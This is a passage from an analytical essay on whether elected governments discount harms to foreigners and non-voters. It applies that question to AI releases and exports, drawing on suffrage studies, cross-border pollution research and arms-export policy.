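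This is a good case for separate electorates, though it depends on circumstances. Song calls the state's role "historically contingent", and Miller would consider new boundaries for a country whose people cannot live together as equals. The case does not justify ignoring foreigners. Song defends the territorial state, then asks how to deal fairly with the harm its policies do outside its borders. Solidarity may make that harder, because voters who care especially about each other have less reason to restrain their government to protect foreigners.

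### Benefits and risks

The federal program to help rural hospitals defend against cyberattacks puts American hospitals first. That seems defensible for the reasons Miller and Song give, since Americans pay for the help and share the institutions that provide it. A hospital in Accra that receives nothing is no worse off than if the program didn't exist.

Letting a company release a dangerous model is different, because the release can leave the hospital in Accra worse off. Solidarity among Americans gives the patients there no reason to accept that risk. A parent may buy shoes for her own child and not for the neighbor's, but she may not throw her trash over the neighbor's fence to save money for the shoes. In some ways a state may demand more of its citizens than of foreigners. It can tax them, draft them or take their houses to build roads, partly because they share in the benefits and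 can vote against the policy.

It is often unclear whether a government has imposed an AI risk or only failed to prevent it. If a criminal uses Fable against a hospital, the criminal chose to attack and the company chose to release the model, while the government only allowed the release. A government is most clearly responsible for its own weapons, less so for exports it licenses, and less still for a release it does nothing to stop. It still has some responsibility for that release if it knew of the danger and could easily have required safeguards.

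The same release may also help the hospital, which could use the model to find flaws in its own software. Governments should count risks to foreigners and keep them in proportion to the benefits, including benefits to the people at risk. Banning every such risk would be too strict, because it would rule out air travel.

Someone who treats benefits and risks differently would need at least two weights for foreigners in the threshold formula. For illustration, they might give foreigners a weight of 10% when handing out software patches and close to 100% when deciding whether to allow a release that could kill them. A government that used 10% for both decisions would meet this standard for the patches but fall well short of it for the release.

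### Consideration without a vote

Miller argues that people with interests at stake can generally demand "due consideration" but not a vote. Laura Valentini, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, also separates the two. She lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but couldn't vote because she was not a citizen. She thinks she was owed some influence because she contributed to the country's shared institutions, not simply because the result affected her. On that view, a patient in Ghana has no similar claim to vote in America, but American officials should still take the patient's interests into account.

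Officials can also give consideration to people who can't possibly vote. An analyst in 2026, for example, can estimate the harm that people born in 2060 may suffer. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, disputes this for people several generations away, arguing that present decisions cannot affect them. His claim relates to the non-identity problem, the puzzle that our choices also change who will be born.

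Consideration is a weak protection because it depends on the people doing the considering. Gould thinks decision-makers need to hear from the distant people their choices affect, not just imagine the effects. The Gates Foundation's work in Botswana supports her view. Fung and Gray relay an account by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, in which the foundation spent about $100 million on treating AIDS there. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality grew and maternal mortality spiked. Some critics blame the high pay for AIDS work, which they say drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. Whether or not they are right, the people of Botswana had little opportunity to influence the program. If an organization trying to help can miss such harm, a government that profits from a risky AI export has even less reason to look for it.

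Democracies can hear from outsiders in many ways without giving them a vote, from public comment periods to non-voting seats in the legislature. None of these requires a full answer to the boundary problem, which *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) calls a distraction in thinking about global reform.

### Who should take part in decisions about AI

"Democratizing AI" can mean giving more people access to it, sharing the profits, or sharing control over how it is built and used. The boundary problem arises mainly for control. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more of these decisions. He argues that wider participation would not meet a real need for legitimacy and would overlap with existing governance. It would also use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create its own moral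 oversights, and be the wrong response to the injustices that prompt these calls. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

The point about overlap is fairly persuasive for Americans, who already elect a Congress that can regulate Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to Ghanaians, who have no vote in those elections. Himmelreich's alternative could still help them. If the US government published its criteria for testing frontier models, foreign officials could at least challenge those criteria. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common skeptical arguments as misconceptions, but grant that democratization may have drawbacks.

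AI companies can also use Miller's and Song's reasons to defend a boundary between staff and outsiders. Employees, unlike the public, share a working culture and have to follow their managers' orders or risk their jobs. A company might therefore ask outsiders to test a model or comment on a policy, but give them less authority than its staff over research and internal oversight. This seems right about who should sit on an internal safety committee.

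But it leaves the protection of outsiders to governments. A patient in Ohio who has no say at Anthropic can complain to a member of Congress, while a patient in Ghana can complain to a Ghanaian legislator, who has far less power over the company. Terry Macdonald, whose work Fung and Gray also discuss, would involve communities near mines and similar sites in regulating the companies involved, without going through their governments. That is easier to arrange for a mine, whose neighbors are known in advance, than for an AI model that could be used against a hospital almost anywhere.

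## Whether governments serve those who vote

The argument's first premise is that elected governments weigh a harm mainly by how much it affects voters. Nobody can observe that weight directly, but economists have compared what governments did for a group before and after giving it the vote or starting to count its votes instead of throwing them away.

### How a voter's loss becomes a politician's loss

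Suppose a governor approves a risky project that costs 20,000 voters $500 each. If one in twenty switches to the governor's opponent, the governor loses 1,000 votes and the opponent gains 1,000, so the margin shifts by 2,000. That could be reason enough to cancel the project in a close race, but the margin wouldn't change if the 20,000 people lived in another country.

Voters can punish a governor for a loss only if they notice it, trace it to the governor's decision and care about it more than whatever else divides the candidates. AI harms could easily fail to meet the first two conditions, so governments may underweight them even when the victims can vote. If criminals used an AI model to lock an Ohio hospital's computers, patients might blame the hospital or the criminals and never learn that federal officials had tested the model and allowed its release.

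Economists who model "distributive politics" assume that politicians give benefits to identifiable groups to win votes. They disagree about whether a politician seeking votes should favor loyal supporters or swing voters, but as Cascio and Washington (2012) note in *Valuing the Vote*, they agree that he or she should favor people who can vote over people who can't. New voters can also gain by electing representatives who share their background or aims. In that case, policy may change because different politicians hold office, rather than because existing politicians have a new incentive.

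### Women's suffrage and child deaths

In American cities in 1900, one child in five died before the age of five. Bacteriologists had recently shown that simple habits such as boiling milk and washing hands could prevent many of these deaths, but teaching the public these habits took money. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, asked whether giving women the vote made governments more willing to spend it. States gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so Miller could check whether each state's trends changed around the date of its own law.

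Legislators' voting changed immediately, and local spending on public health rose sharply, with much of the money going to door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The entire decline came from infectious diseases that hygiene can prevent, whereas general prosperity would probably have reduced deaths from other causes too.

In an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), Miller tested whether states that chose to let women vote were already turning their attention to children. Child mortality did not change unusually just before the laws passed. The effect of suffrage was also no different in states that let women vote only when the Nineteenth Amendment forced them to, which is hard to explain if the effect came from a state's existing concern for children.

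The draft also quotes a historian on why Congress funded a national program for mothers and infants in 1921. The "principal force moving Congress was fear of being punished at the polls". Congress let the program lapse in 1929, by which time politicians had seen that women did not vote as a bloc. (Doctors had also lobbied against it.)

Mothers' votes protected children, who could not vote before or after these reforms. Miller's results are therefore good evidence that politicians respond to what voters want, but they don't show that politicians consider only harm to voters themselves.

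### Electronic voting in Brazil

Brazil gives a cleaner test, because officials there enfranchised people more or less by accident. Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its legislature in 1998, too many to list on a ballot, and 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded about a quarter of the votes as blank or invalid. The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad, which showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who had typed a wrong number. Invalid votes fell, which the machine's head designer called "a surprise", because the authority had wanted only to count votes faster and more cheaply.

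In 1998 Brazil had too few electronic voting machines for every municipality, so with a few exceptions only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above and just below that line, which were otherwise very similar. The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points but didn't change turnout. The gain was nearly 15 points where illiteracy was above the median and about 9 where it was below, so most of the newly counted voters probably had little schooling.

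Fujiwara used the timing of the switch to voting machines to find its effect on policy. In a state where 70% of voters lived in municipalities above the line, 70% switched between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and the other 30% switched by 2002. In a state where only 30% lived above the line, most of the change came between 1998 and 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first kind of state up to 1998 and faster in the second kind afterward, as it should have if the newly counted votes affected it. An unrelated cause could explain this pattern only if it also reversed direction at the 1998 election.

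In Brazil, counting the votes of roughly another tenth of the electorate raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely on public clinics, while richer ones often pay for private care. Among mothers without schooling, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point, about 7% of the average rate. More educated mothers saw no such change. Brazil has only 27 states, so I trust the direction of these effects more than their exact size.

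### The Voting Rights Act and state money

Cascio and Washington studied how politicians divide money between groups, which is closer to the question of how much weight governments give each group. Until the Voting Rights Act abolished literacy tests in 1965, seven of the eleven southern states used them to keep Black citizens from registering. In those seven states, average Black registration rose from about 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968, while in the other four it rose from 60% to 71%.

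Cascio and Washington compared state funding before and after the Voting Rights Act, in counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and in states with and without literacy tests. They found that funds shifted toward counties with more Black residents, and that the shift was larger where the tests had been in force, as would be expected if the vote attracts money. For every 10 percentage points of Black population, a county in a former literacy-test state gained about 5% more in state transfers per person. The average county in those states gained 12.4% over about fifteen years. A later version of the study put the increase at 16.4%, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). Nearly three-quarters of the transfers paid for education.

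Black southerners held no governorships and few legislative seats in this period, so most of the change came from white politicians responding to new voters. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963. At his 1971 inauguration he said that Alabama "belongs to us all", and he later courted Black voters. It seems unlikely that so many politicians changed their convictions at the same time.

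County figures don't show who benefited within a county, and white officials could have kept the new money for white schools. But Black teenagers' school enrollment also rose in the counties that gained funds. The results held when Cascio and Washington accounted for other changes in the 1960s, including school desegregation and the redrawing of legislative districts.

In Equitable Growth's *Voting rights equal economic progress*, Abhay Aneja and Carlos Avenancio-León compare neighboring counties and credit the Voting Rights Act with about a fifth of the narrowing of the wage gap between Black and white men in the South from 1950 to 1980. They also report a modest loss for Black workers after the Supreme Court weakened federal enforcement of the act in 2013.

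### From new voters to people who never vote

These studies are strong evidence that votes affect policy. They are weaker evidence about foreigners and future people, who have never gained the vote, so researchers cannot compare how policy treated them before and after.

These studies also measure how much a group gained, so they don't show how much weight it had to begin with. Brazilian states were already running clinics for people whose ballots they threw away. The 34% rise in health spending is large, but the spending that existed before it suggests that politicians already gave poor people some weight.

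Southern schools provide rare evidence of what a government does for people who remain without a vote. Poll taxes, literacy tests and fear of retribution still kept most Black women in the South from voting when women won suffrage. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav estimate in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* (2018) that suffrage raised school spending by 23% in southern cities. When local education spending in the South grew by 10%, it grew by 10% for white schools and by 5.2% to 6.3% for Black schools. Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage still gained about 0.9 years of schooling, relative to an average of 5.2 years.

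So people without a vote got a little over half the proportional increase, under governments that were openly hostile to them. Kose and her co-authors suggest that part of the money reached Black schools through fixed formulas or customs for dividing budgets, and that Black women's organizations sometimes persuaded white ones to lobby for them. Patients in Ghana have much less access to either route, because no American budget formula includes their hospital and few of them belong to organizations with American branches.

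Foreigners have some advantages over these new voters, such as governments that can bargain for them. But Black southerners and poor Brazilians were citizens who lived under the same laws as other voters and could go to the same courts. Winning the vote removed one of several obstacles they faced. If Ghanaians got a few seats in Congress, American politicians might court them as Wallace courted Black Alabamians, or unite against them.

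All three studies also concern services such as schools and clinics, so we can't learn from them how often officials hesitate before approving something that could harm people abroad.

### The data center votes of 2026

American voters had a chance to act on one of AI's downsides on November 3, 2026. Ten states had 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

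People near a data center bear these burdens themselves, and many are easy to notice. The votes show that Americans will turn down AI investment when it burdens them. Because no measure required voters to give something up for strangers, the results aren't evidence that they would ignore harm to others. A vote in Ohio on whether to restrict data centers there to protect hospitals in Ghana would test that.

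The results are also limited evidence about elected officials, because ballot measures let voters decide directly. It is unclear where the rejected projects will go. If a company builds in a town with weaker opposition, or in another country, the voters have protected themselves by moving the burden to someone else, whether or not they meant to.

### Supporters and public goods

Autocrats need supporters too, so a government without elections may still treat foreigners, who have no vote, worse than its own people. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory to explain how the need for supporters affects policy. The "selectorate" is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader. The "winning coalition" is the group within it whose support the leader needs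 to stay in power. This coalition may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water. Suppose the leader has $1 billion, which would buy a water system worth $300 to each user.

| Supporters needed | Cash for each supporter | Value of clean water to each |
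|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $300 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $300 |
| 10 million | $100 | $300 |

A leader who depends on 1,000 supporters does better to hand out cash, but one who depends on 10 million can better keep their loyalty with a water system, which may also bring clean water to millions of people outside the coalition. This doesn't require the leader to be any kinder. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib count the incentive to supply public goods among the main arguments for democracy, and think it can survive even radical changes brought by AI.

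However, the goods only need to reach the leader's supporters. The numbers in the table would stay the same if the water system dumped sewage into a river that flows abroad. An AI safety rule that protects everyone would be a public good in this sense, but so would a system that protects only American hospitals. If the second is cheaper, a leader who answers only to Americans will prefer it. The theory therefore predicts that democracies will look after their own residents better than autocracies do, but it doesn't predict the same for foreigners.

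Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since argued that a large coalition can even work against foreigners. A democratic leader who wants a policy concession from an autocrat can often get it in exchange for aid. The autocrat has few supporters to compensate, so little aid is needed, and the harm from the concession falls on the autocrat's subjects.

The effect of coalition size is hard to separate from the effect of democracy itself, because the theory's original tests measured coalition size largely with ratings of how governments choose their leaders, and political scientists use the same ratings to score democracy. Comparisons of democracies with autocracies have also given mixed results, even on domestic spending. Fujiwara cites some economists who found that democratization raised this spending and others who found no difference in policy between democracies and autocracies.

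### Climate promises and climate results

Cutting greenhouse gases is a better test of how governments treat foreigners, because most of the benefit goes to people abroad. In *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* (2002), Eric Neumayer found that democracies signed and ratified more environmental treaties than autocracies, joined more international environmental organizations and protected a larger share of their land. He studied commitments because governments control them more directly than they control the state of the environment.

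In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied climate commitments and emissions in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

One explanation is that voters reward leaders for signing treaties but punish them for raising fuel prices. Democracies would then give foreigners' losses more weight in speeches than in decisions. But emissions also depend on wealth, industry and local energy sources, which change slowly, and the data end before the Kyoto Protocol's first round of binding targets began in 2008. The results are some evidence that democracies cooperate more, but little evidence that people affected by a neighbouring country's emissions are better off when that country holds elections.

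### Rivers and promotions in China

Researchers can use Chinese provinces to study how borders affect the decisions of officials who don't face competitive elections. A provincial leader's career depends on superiors in Beijing, who for decades promoted officials mainly for economic growth. A paper mill just upstream of the provincial border added to the province's growth, while most of its pollution flowed into the next province.

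Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, studied readings from 499 monitoring stations between 2004 and 2010, focusing on chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution. Before the rules changed, the average was about 70% higher at border stations than inside provinces, according to *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version. Provincial leaders were letting pollution harm their neighbors without any pressure from voters to do so. Researchers have found similar patterns at borders between democracies.

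Under the five-year plan that began in 2006, Beijing made promotion depend on cutting chemical oxygen demand. Leaders who missed the target risked demerits or removal, and a downstream province could report an upstream one. Pollution then fell across the country, by about 2 milligrams per liter more at provincial borders than elsewhere. The effect was stronger where leaders were young enough to hope for further promotion. New plants in the pulp and paper industry, the largest industrial source of this pollution, also opened farther from border stations than before.

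Water at the border stations started out dirtier, so it had more room to improve. But levels of petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which are more dangerous to health and were not in the promotion criteria, did not fall faster at the borders. This suggests officials were responding to the target rather than to any new concern for people downstream. The central government ran the stations, which made it harder for local officials to fake the readings.

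When Beijing demanded earlier pollution cuts in 2001, provinces seem to have met part of their obligation by moving pollution to their downstream borders. *Polluting thy neighbor* (Cai, Chen and Gong, 2016) reports that the most downstream county of a province afterward had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise identical counties, and that officials there collected pollution fees more leniently. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* reports that even where Beijing monitored water quality, regulation tightened only within a few kilometers upstream of each station, where a factory's discharge would affect the reading.

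An autocracy doesn't necessarily treat all of its own people alike either. *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a major 2006 air pollution rule cut sulfur dioxide less in rural counties than in urban ones. For every 1% reduction that Beijing required of a prefecture, emissions fell by 0.71% less in its rural counties, and illness there was 0.35% higher. Rural areas gained no extra output or jobs in return.

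### Whether democracy is the cause

The Chinese provinces neglected people across a border even without elections, and neglected them less once those people's water affected officials' careers. That fits a broader version of the first premise, in which officials weigh a harm mainly by how much it affects the people who can advance or end their careers. Those people include voters in a democracy, whereas in China they are senior party officials.

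Governments' neglect of foreigners therefore has little to do with democracy. American and Chinese officials both answer to people inside their own countries, and neither loses a job over harm to a hospital in Accra. Abolishing elections would not fix this, and selectorate theory suggests it would probably also leave more of a country's own residents unprotected.

For residents without a vote, elections are closer to being the cause of neglect. The Voting Rights Act changed who could vote in the South without changing any borders, and public spending then shifted toward the new voters. Future people are a different case because they have no say in either democracies or autocracies, though voters' short time horizons might make democracies serve them worse or better than autocracies do.

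Beijing could make upstream leaders care about downstream water because it had authority over both provinces. No government has authority over both the United States and Ghana, so an American official's incentives would have to change through American politics or pressure from other states.

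## Evidence from pollution that crosses borders

Suffrage reforms show how governments treat people who gain the vote. Researchers can also study people who lose a vote when a new border is drawn. For example, if a town splits from the county upstream and forms its own, its residents can no longer vote for the upstream officials, but the upstream county's sewage still flows past their homes. Researchers can measure whether the water gets dirtier after the split.

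Pollution is the clearest test of whether governments neglect outsiders. A given amount of sewage does the same damage on either side of a political border, so if officials allow more of it where outsiders will bear the damage, the border is the likely reason. Pollution also resembles a dangerous AI release more than schools and clinics do, because in both cases the government is allowing a harm rather than withholding a benefit.

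### A mayor who counts only constituents

Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, start from a simple model of a river that runs through a county. People on the banks gain from activities that pollute it. The pollution harms everyone downstream, though less with distance as it breaks down. A mayor who cares only about constituents allows a person at point x to pollute up to the amount q at which

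u′(q) − c = [∫ e^(−α(t − x)) f(t) dt, from t = x to t = b] / f(x)

The left side is what the person gains from polluting slightly more, after costs. On the right, f is the number of people living at each point, α is the rate at which the pollution fades, and b is the border where the river leaves the county. The integral adds up the harm to everyone between x and b. It stops at b because people beyond the border can't vote for the mayor.

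Suppose people are spread evenly along the river and the pollution halves every 10 kilometers. The table shows the share of the total harm that a mayor would count, depending on how much weight the mayor gives outsiders.

| Distance from source to exit border | Weight 0% | Weight 50% | Weight 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 75% | 88% | 100% |
| 10 km | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 km | 7% | 53% | 100% |

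An impartial mayor has no reason to treat a sewage pipe near the border differently from one farther upstream. A mayor who gives outsiders no weight counts 75% of the harm from a pipe 20 kilometers upstream of the border, but only 7% of the harm from a pipe 1 kilometer upstream.

Lipscomb and Mobarak derive four predictions for a mayor of the second kind:

1. Pollution rises as the river approaches the border where it leaves the county.
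2. It rises faster the closer the river gets.
3. The trend breaks at the border, because the next mayor allows less new pollution at the upstream end of the next county.
4. A stretch of river that crosses more borders picks up more pollution.

### Brazil's redrawn counties

Brazilian counties can fine polluters, and their zoning influences whether settlements without sewers grow up beside a river. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as districts split off by referendum.

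These splits let Lipscomb and Mobarak compare each station with itself, before and after the borders around it moved. Simpler comparisons could mislead, because water near borders might be dirtier if borders run through crowded places, or if officials put monitoring stations where they already suspected pollution. The study used 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream stations between 1990 and 2007, and borders changed at least once for about half the pairs. It measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen used up as organic matter in the water breaks down, which is a standard sign of sewage.

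Pollution rose by 1.5–3% for every kilometer closer a river came to its exit border, and by about 3% for each extra border it crossed. These results support the first and fourth predictions. The evidence for a break at the border is weaker, and in several tests the break could be due to chance. The evidence for the second prediction, that pollution rises faster near the border, also looks weak because it depends on fitting a particular curve. When Lipscomb and Mobarak used a more flexible method, they couldn't rule out that pollution rises at a constant rate.

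Districts that split off might have been growing quickly, and polluting more, for reasons unrelated to the border. To check, Lipscomb and Mobarak analyzed the data as if the splits had happened some years earlier. Pollution didn't rise toward the future borders. Crossing a future border did seem to add about 2%, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also found no systematic border pattern in measures of soil erosion, which comes largely from farmland and is hard for a mayor to change. In satellite images, night-time lights grew slightly more along the stretches of river that had become the downstream end of a county, which fits the idea that pollution rose there because mayors let settlements grow.

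A typical new border raised pollution at a nearby station by about 9%. At an average station, that increase brings the water close to the level at which Americans consider it unfit for recreation, though Lipscomb and Mobarak doubt that a casual observer would notice the change.

### Rivers shared by states and countries

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the EPA can let a state issue and enforce its own water pollution permits. States took over at different times, so Sigman could compare water quality at about 500 monitoring stations before and after the upstream state gained control (*Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, 2004). Her index of water quality was 4% lower downstream of states that ran their own permit programs, at a cost of about $17 million a year. Where a river formed the border between two states, the drop was 6%, but that result was less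 robust.

Voters on both sides of a state line help elect the president, who oversees the EPA, but voters on only one side elect the governor. Sigman's result therefore suggests that downstream residents are worse off when the decision passes to officials they can't vote for. The EPA can take back control in principle, but when Arkansas refused to impose federal limits on municipal sewage, the agency's regional office called taking back control "an unrealistic option".

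States also seem to neglect cleanup near their borders. Meng (2022) studied American policies on diffuse water pollution, such as runoff, and found that rivers within 30 kilometers of a state border were less likely to receive treatment under the two more decentralized policies. A state can choose which rivers to clean even if it can't choose where runoff enters them.

The evidence on rivers between countries is less certain. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (Sigman 2002) compared international with domestic rivers using United Nations monitoring data. Sigman concluded that free riding, where a country leaves its neighbors to bear the harm from its pollution, may make international rivers substantially dirtier. But the estimates changed when she adjusted for lasting differences between countries. Some countries may have dirtier rivers everywhere, which is hard to separate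 from an effect of borders without following the same places through a change of policy.

Dams can also harm countries downstream by diverting water, blocking fish and changing a river's seasonal flow. Olmstead and Sigman (2014), in *Damming the Commons*, mapped 4,594 large dams in 381 river basins. Comparing areas within the same basin, and allowing for differences between countries, they found more dams in areas upstream of a foreign country. In their account, a government considering a dam is more likely to build it if foreigners will bear some of the harm. They don't claim that governments look for such sites. Their sample includes autocracies, so it is evidence about governments in general.

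Some dams help people downstream, for example by controlling floods. Olmstead and Sigman note that countries might build too few of these, for the same reason that they build too many harmful ones. In some of their estimates, the excess of dams was smaller just upstream of the border, where a foreign country may share the benefits.

### Power plants and the wind

American states have accused each other of exporting air pollution for more than a century. In 1907, Georgia won a Supreme Court case over fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee. *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) compared the locations of 16,211 major air polluters and 20,536 sites that generate hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of site need roads, water and nearby towns, but the wind carries away only the air pollution. The odds that a site was an air polluter rather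 than a waste generator were 22.4% lower at the point farthest from a state's downwind border than at the border.

The study doesn't show whether state governments or companies are responsible. A company may prefer the downwind border because people in the next state have no legislators who can block the project. In that case the neighbors' lack of a vote still matters, but it affects the company's choice of site rather than a decision by the state. *Gone with the Wind* (American Journal of Political Science, 2016) finds that the pattern is weaker in states with strong environmental programs and stronger in those that use more incentives to attract industry, so government policy probably plays some part.

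A coal plant near a border may be there for the water, because coal plants need a lot of it and many borders follow rivers. To avoid this problem, Morehouse and Rubin (2026), in *Downwind and Out*, used wind direction. If nobody considered where the smoke would go, about half of all plants should have less of their own county downwind than upwind. The 2021 draft, *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?*, reports that 57.7% of 515 coal plants did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

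Natural gas plants serve as the comparison because they face similar constraints, such as the need for transmission lines, but pollute much less. Their owners and local officials therefore have little reason to care about wind direction. If some hidden feature of the landscape explained the coal result, gas plants should show the same pattern, but only 48.7% of 1,258 gas plants had less of their county downwind than upwind.

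Federal rules may have added to the incentive. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators generally judge air quality by monitors within a county or region, and a place that fails the standard may have to install expensive equipment or stop building new plants. A coal plant whose smoke leaves the county quickly is less likely to make its own area fail. Within six hours, 99% of coal plants' emissions have left the plant's county and half have left its state.

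### How much outsiders count

These studies show that governments, or the companies they regulate, shift some harm onto outsiders when they can, though the shift is fairly small. Morehouse and Rubin's result looks much like what we would see if planners had chosen about 15% of the coal sites with the wind in mind and the rest at random. Many plants still stood upwind of most of their county, because water, railways and local opposition also affected the choice of site.

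It is hard to estimate from such effects how much weight mayors give downstream residents. In Lipscomb and Mobarak's simulations, the sharper rise near the border and the break at the border are no longer easy to see once the mayor gives downstream residents a weight of 50%. These two predictions also have the weakest support in the real data. The steady rise toward the border suggests a weight below 100%, but the data don't show that it is below 50%, let alone zero.

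Brazilian mayors and American governors must meet national minimum standards, which further complicates the estimate. The effect may be modest as much because of those standards as because of any concern for the neighbors. No higher government sets such standards between countries, so neglect could be worse there, as Sigman's study of international rivers suggests. However, the evidence on pollution between countries is also the least reliable.

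### Where cooperation reduced the effect

Brazil began setting up river basin committees, where counties, state and federal officials and water users negotiate. Where there was no committee, pollution rose by 2.1% for each kilometer closer to the border where the river leaves the county, compared with 0.3% where a committee was operating. Only 339 of the measurements came from places with committees, and the difference could be due to chance. Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result "only suggestive". They also write that the border effect disappears when neighboring mayors belong to the same party, but the coefficients in their table imply that the effect is almost the same whether or not the mayors share a party.

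Olmstead and Sigman found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing reduce the excess of dams upstream of foreigners. Trade might help too, because trading partners can exchange more favors and punish each other in more ways. Sigman (2002), in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, found somewhat cleaner water in rivers shared by countries that trade heavily, but the effect was small and not very robust.

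American air pollution law has had mixed results. Before the Clean Air Act of 1963, about 65% of new coal plants went into counties on a state border, and afterward exactly half did. But the share of plants with less of their county downwind than upwind stayed at about 58%. The law now forbids a state from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet air quality standards, yet states have continued to sue over pollution from upwind.

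### How far AI resembles a river

Whether governments will treat AI harms the way they treat cross-border pollution depends partly on whether they can direct the harm abroad, and on whether anyone can measure it, trace it to its source or send it back there.

Some AI harms are easier to direct than sewage. A mayor needs a site near the border to send sewage abroad, but a company that sells surveillance software to a foreign police force determines where most of the harm will fall by choosing that customer. The harm from a widely released model is more like soil washing off farms in Brazil, because a government that allows the release can't decide whether criminals will use the model against a hospital in Ohio or one in Accra. But it can decide which country's hospitals to help defend, much as American states can decide which rivers to clean.

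Harm from AI is harder to measure than pollution. Monitoring stations take the same kind of reading on both sides of a border, but AI has no equivalent. Some harms are easy to count, such as the days a hospital's computers were down, but a protester may never learn that software picked him out of a crowd. If nobody records an AI harm abroad, officials will have little reason to reduce it, just as Chinese officials had little reason to cut the pollutants that didn't affect their promotions. Researchers will also struggle to show that anyone is neglecting it.

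Victims also need to know whom to blame. Measurements from two stations on a river can narrow down where sewage enters. Sales of surveillance software usually have a contract, even if the public never sees it. A cyberattack is harder to trace because the attacker may hide and may have used several companies' models or none, so the Ghanaian government might not know which country's rules to complain about.

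Finally, a river carries pollution only downstream, so the people it harms can't pollute the upstream country in return. Similarly, software that identifies protesters in a foreign capital does little direct harm to voters in the country that exports it. A model that is good at hacking is different, because criminals can use it against the country that allowed its release.

| AI harm | Can a government steer it outward? | Can others measure and trace it? | Does it return to the sender? | Closest pollutant |
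|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance software sold to foreign police | Yes, through the choice of customer | Sales sometimes, arrests less often | Rarely | Sewage in a river |
| Autonomous weapons used abroad | Yes, through the choice of target | Deaths often, the cause of a mistake less often | Mainly through retaliation | Sewage in a river |
| Cyberattacks using a widely available model | Partly, by defending its own hospitals first | Damage often, the model less often | Often | Smoke from a tall chimney |
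| Global catastrophe | No | Perhaps too late to matter | Yes | Greenhouse gases |

The comparison with greenhouse gases is imperfect because a government may have a stronger selfish reason to act on AI. Most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes abroad, so each country has an incentive to leave the cutting to others. But an AI catastrophe might come from a single developer, in which case the government that regulates that developer could save all of its own voters by acting alone.

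The pollution studies are therefore most relevant to surveillance and weapons, and even there the analogy may be too optimistic. A government downstream of a polluter usually wants the pollution to stop and can complain on its residents' behalf. But when a company exports surveillance software to a foreign police force, the victims' own government is the customer, so it has less reason to complain.

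## Evidence from exports of arms and surveillance technology

Arms sales can also benefit one country while harming people who have no vote there. When a government buys fighter jets and uses them to bomb its own villages, the country that built the jets gets the wages and profits, and the villagers may have no vote at home either. Sewage crosses a border without anyone's permission, but Western companies need a government license to export weapons, so each sale is some evidence of what officials were willing to allow.

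The people who gain from a sale are also well placed to defend it. If canceling an order would close a factory with 5,000 workers, the workers will know who canceled it, and their legislator will hear from them and from the company, whereas the villagers have no legislator in the exporting country. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, note that some analysts doubt that arms exports do much for a national economy. But weapons factories can be important employers in particular regions, and those regions' politicians have reason to protect them.

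### Whether Western exporters avoid abusive buyers

In 1997 Britain's foreign secretary, Robin Cook, pledged that his government would not allow arms sales to regimes that might use them for repression at home or aggression abroad. France, Germany and the United States also made it policy in the 1990s to consider a buyer's human rights record. These promises make the evidence easier to interpret, because researchers can judge the four governments by a standard those governments chose.

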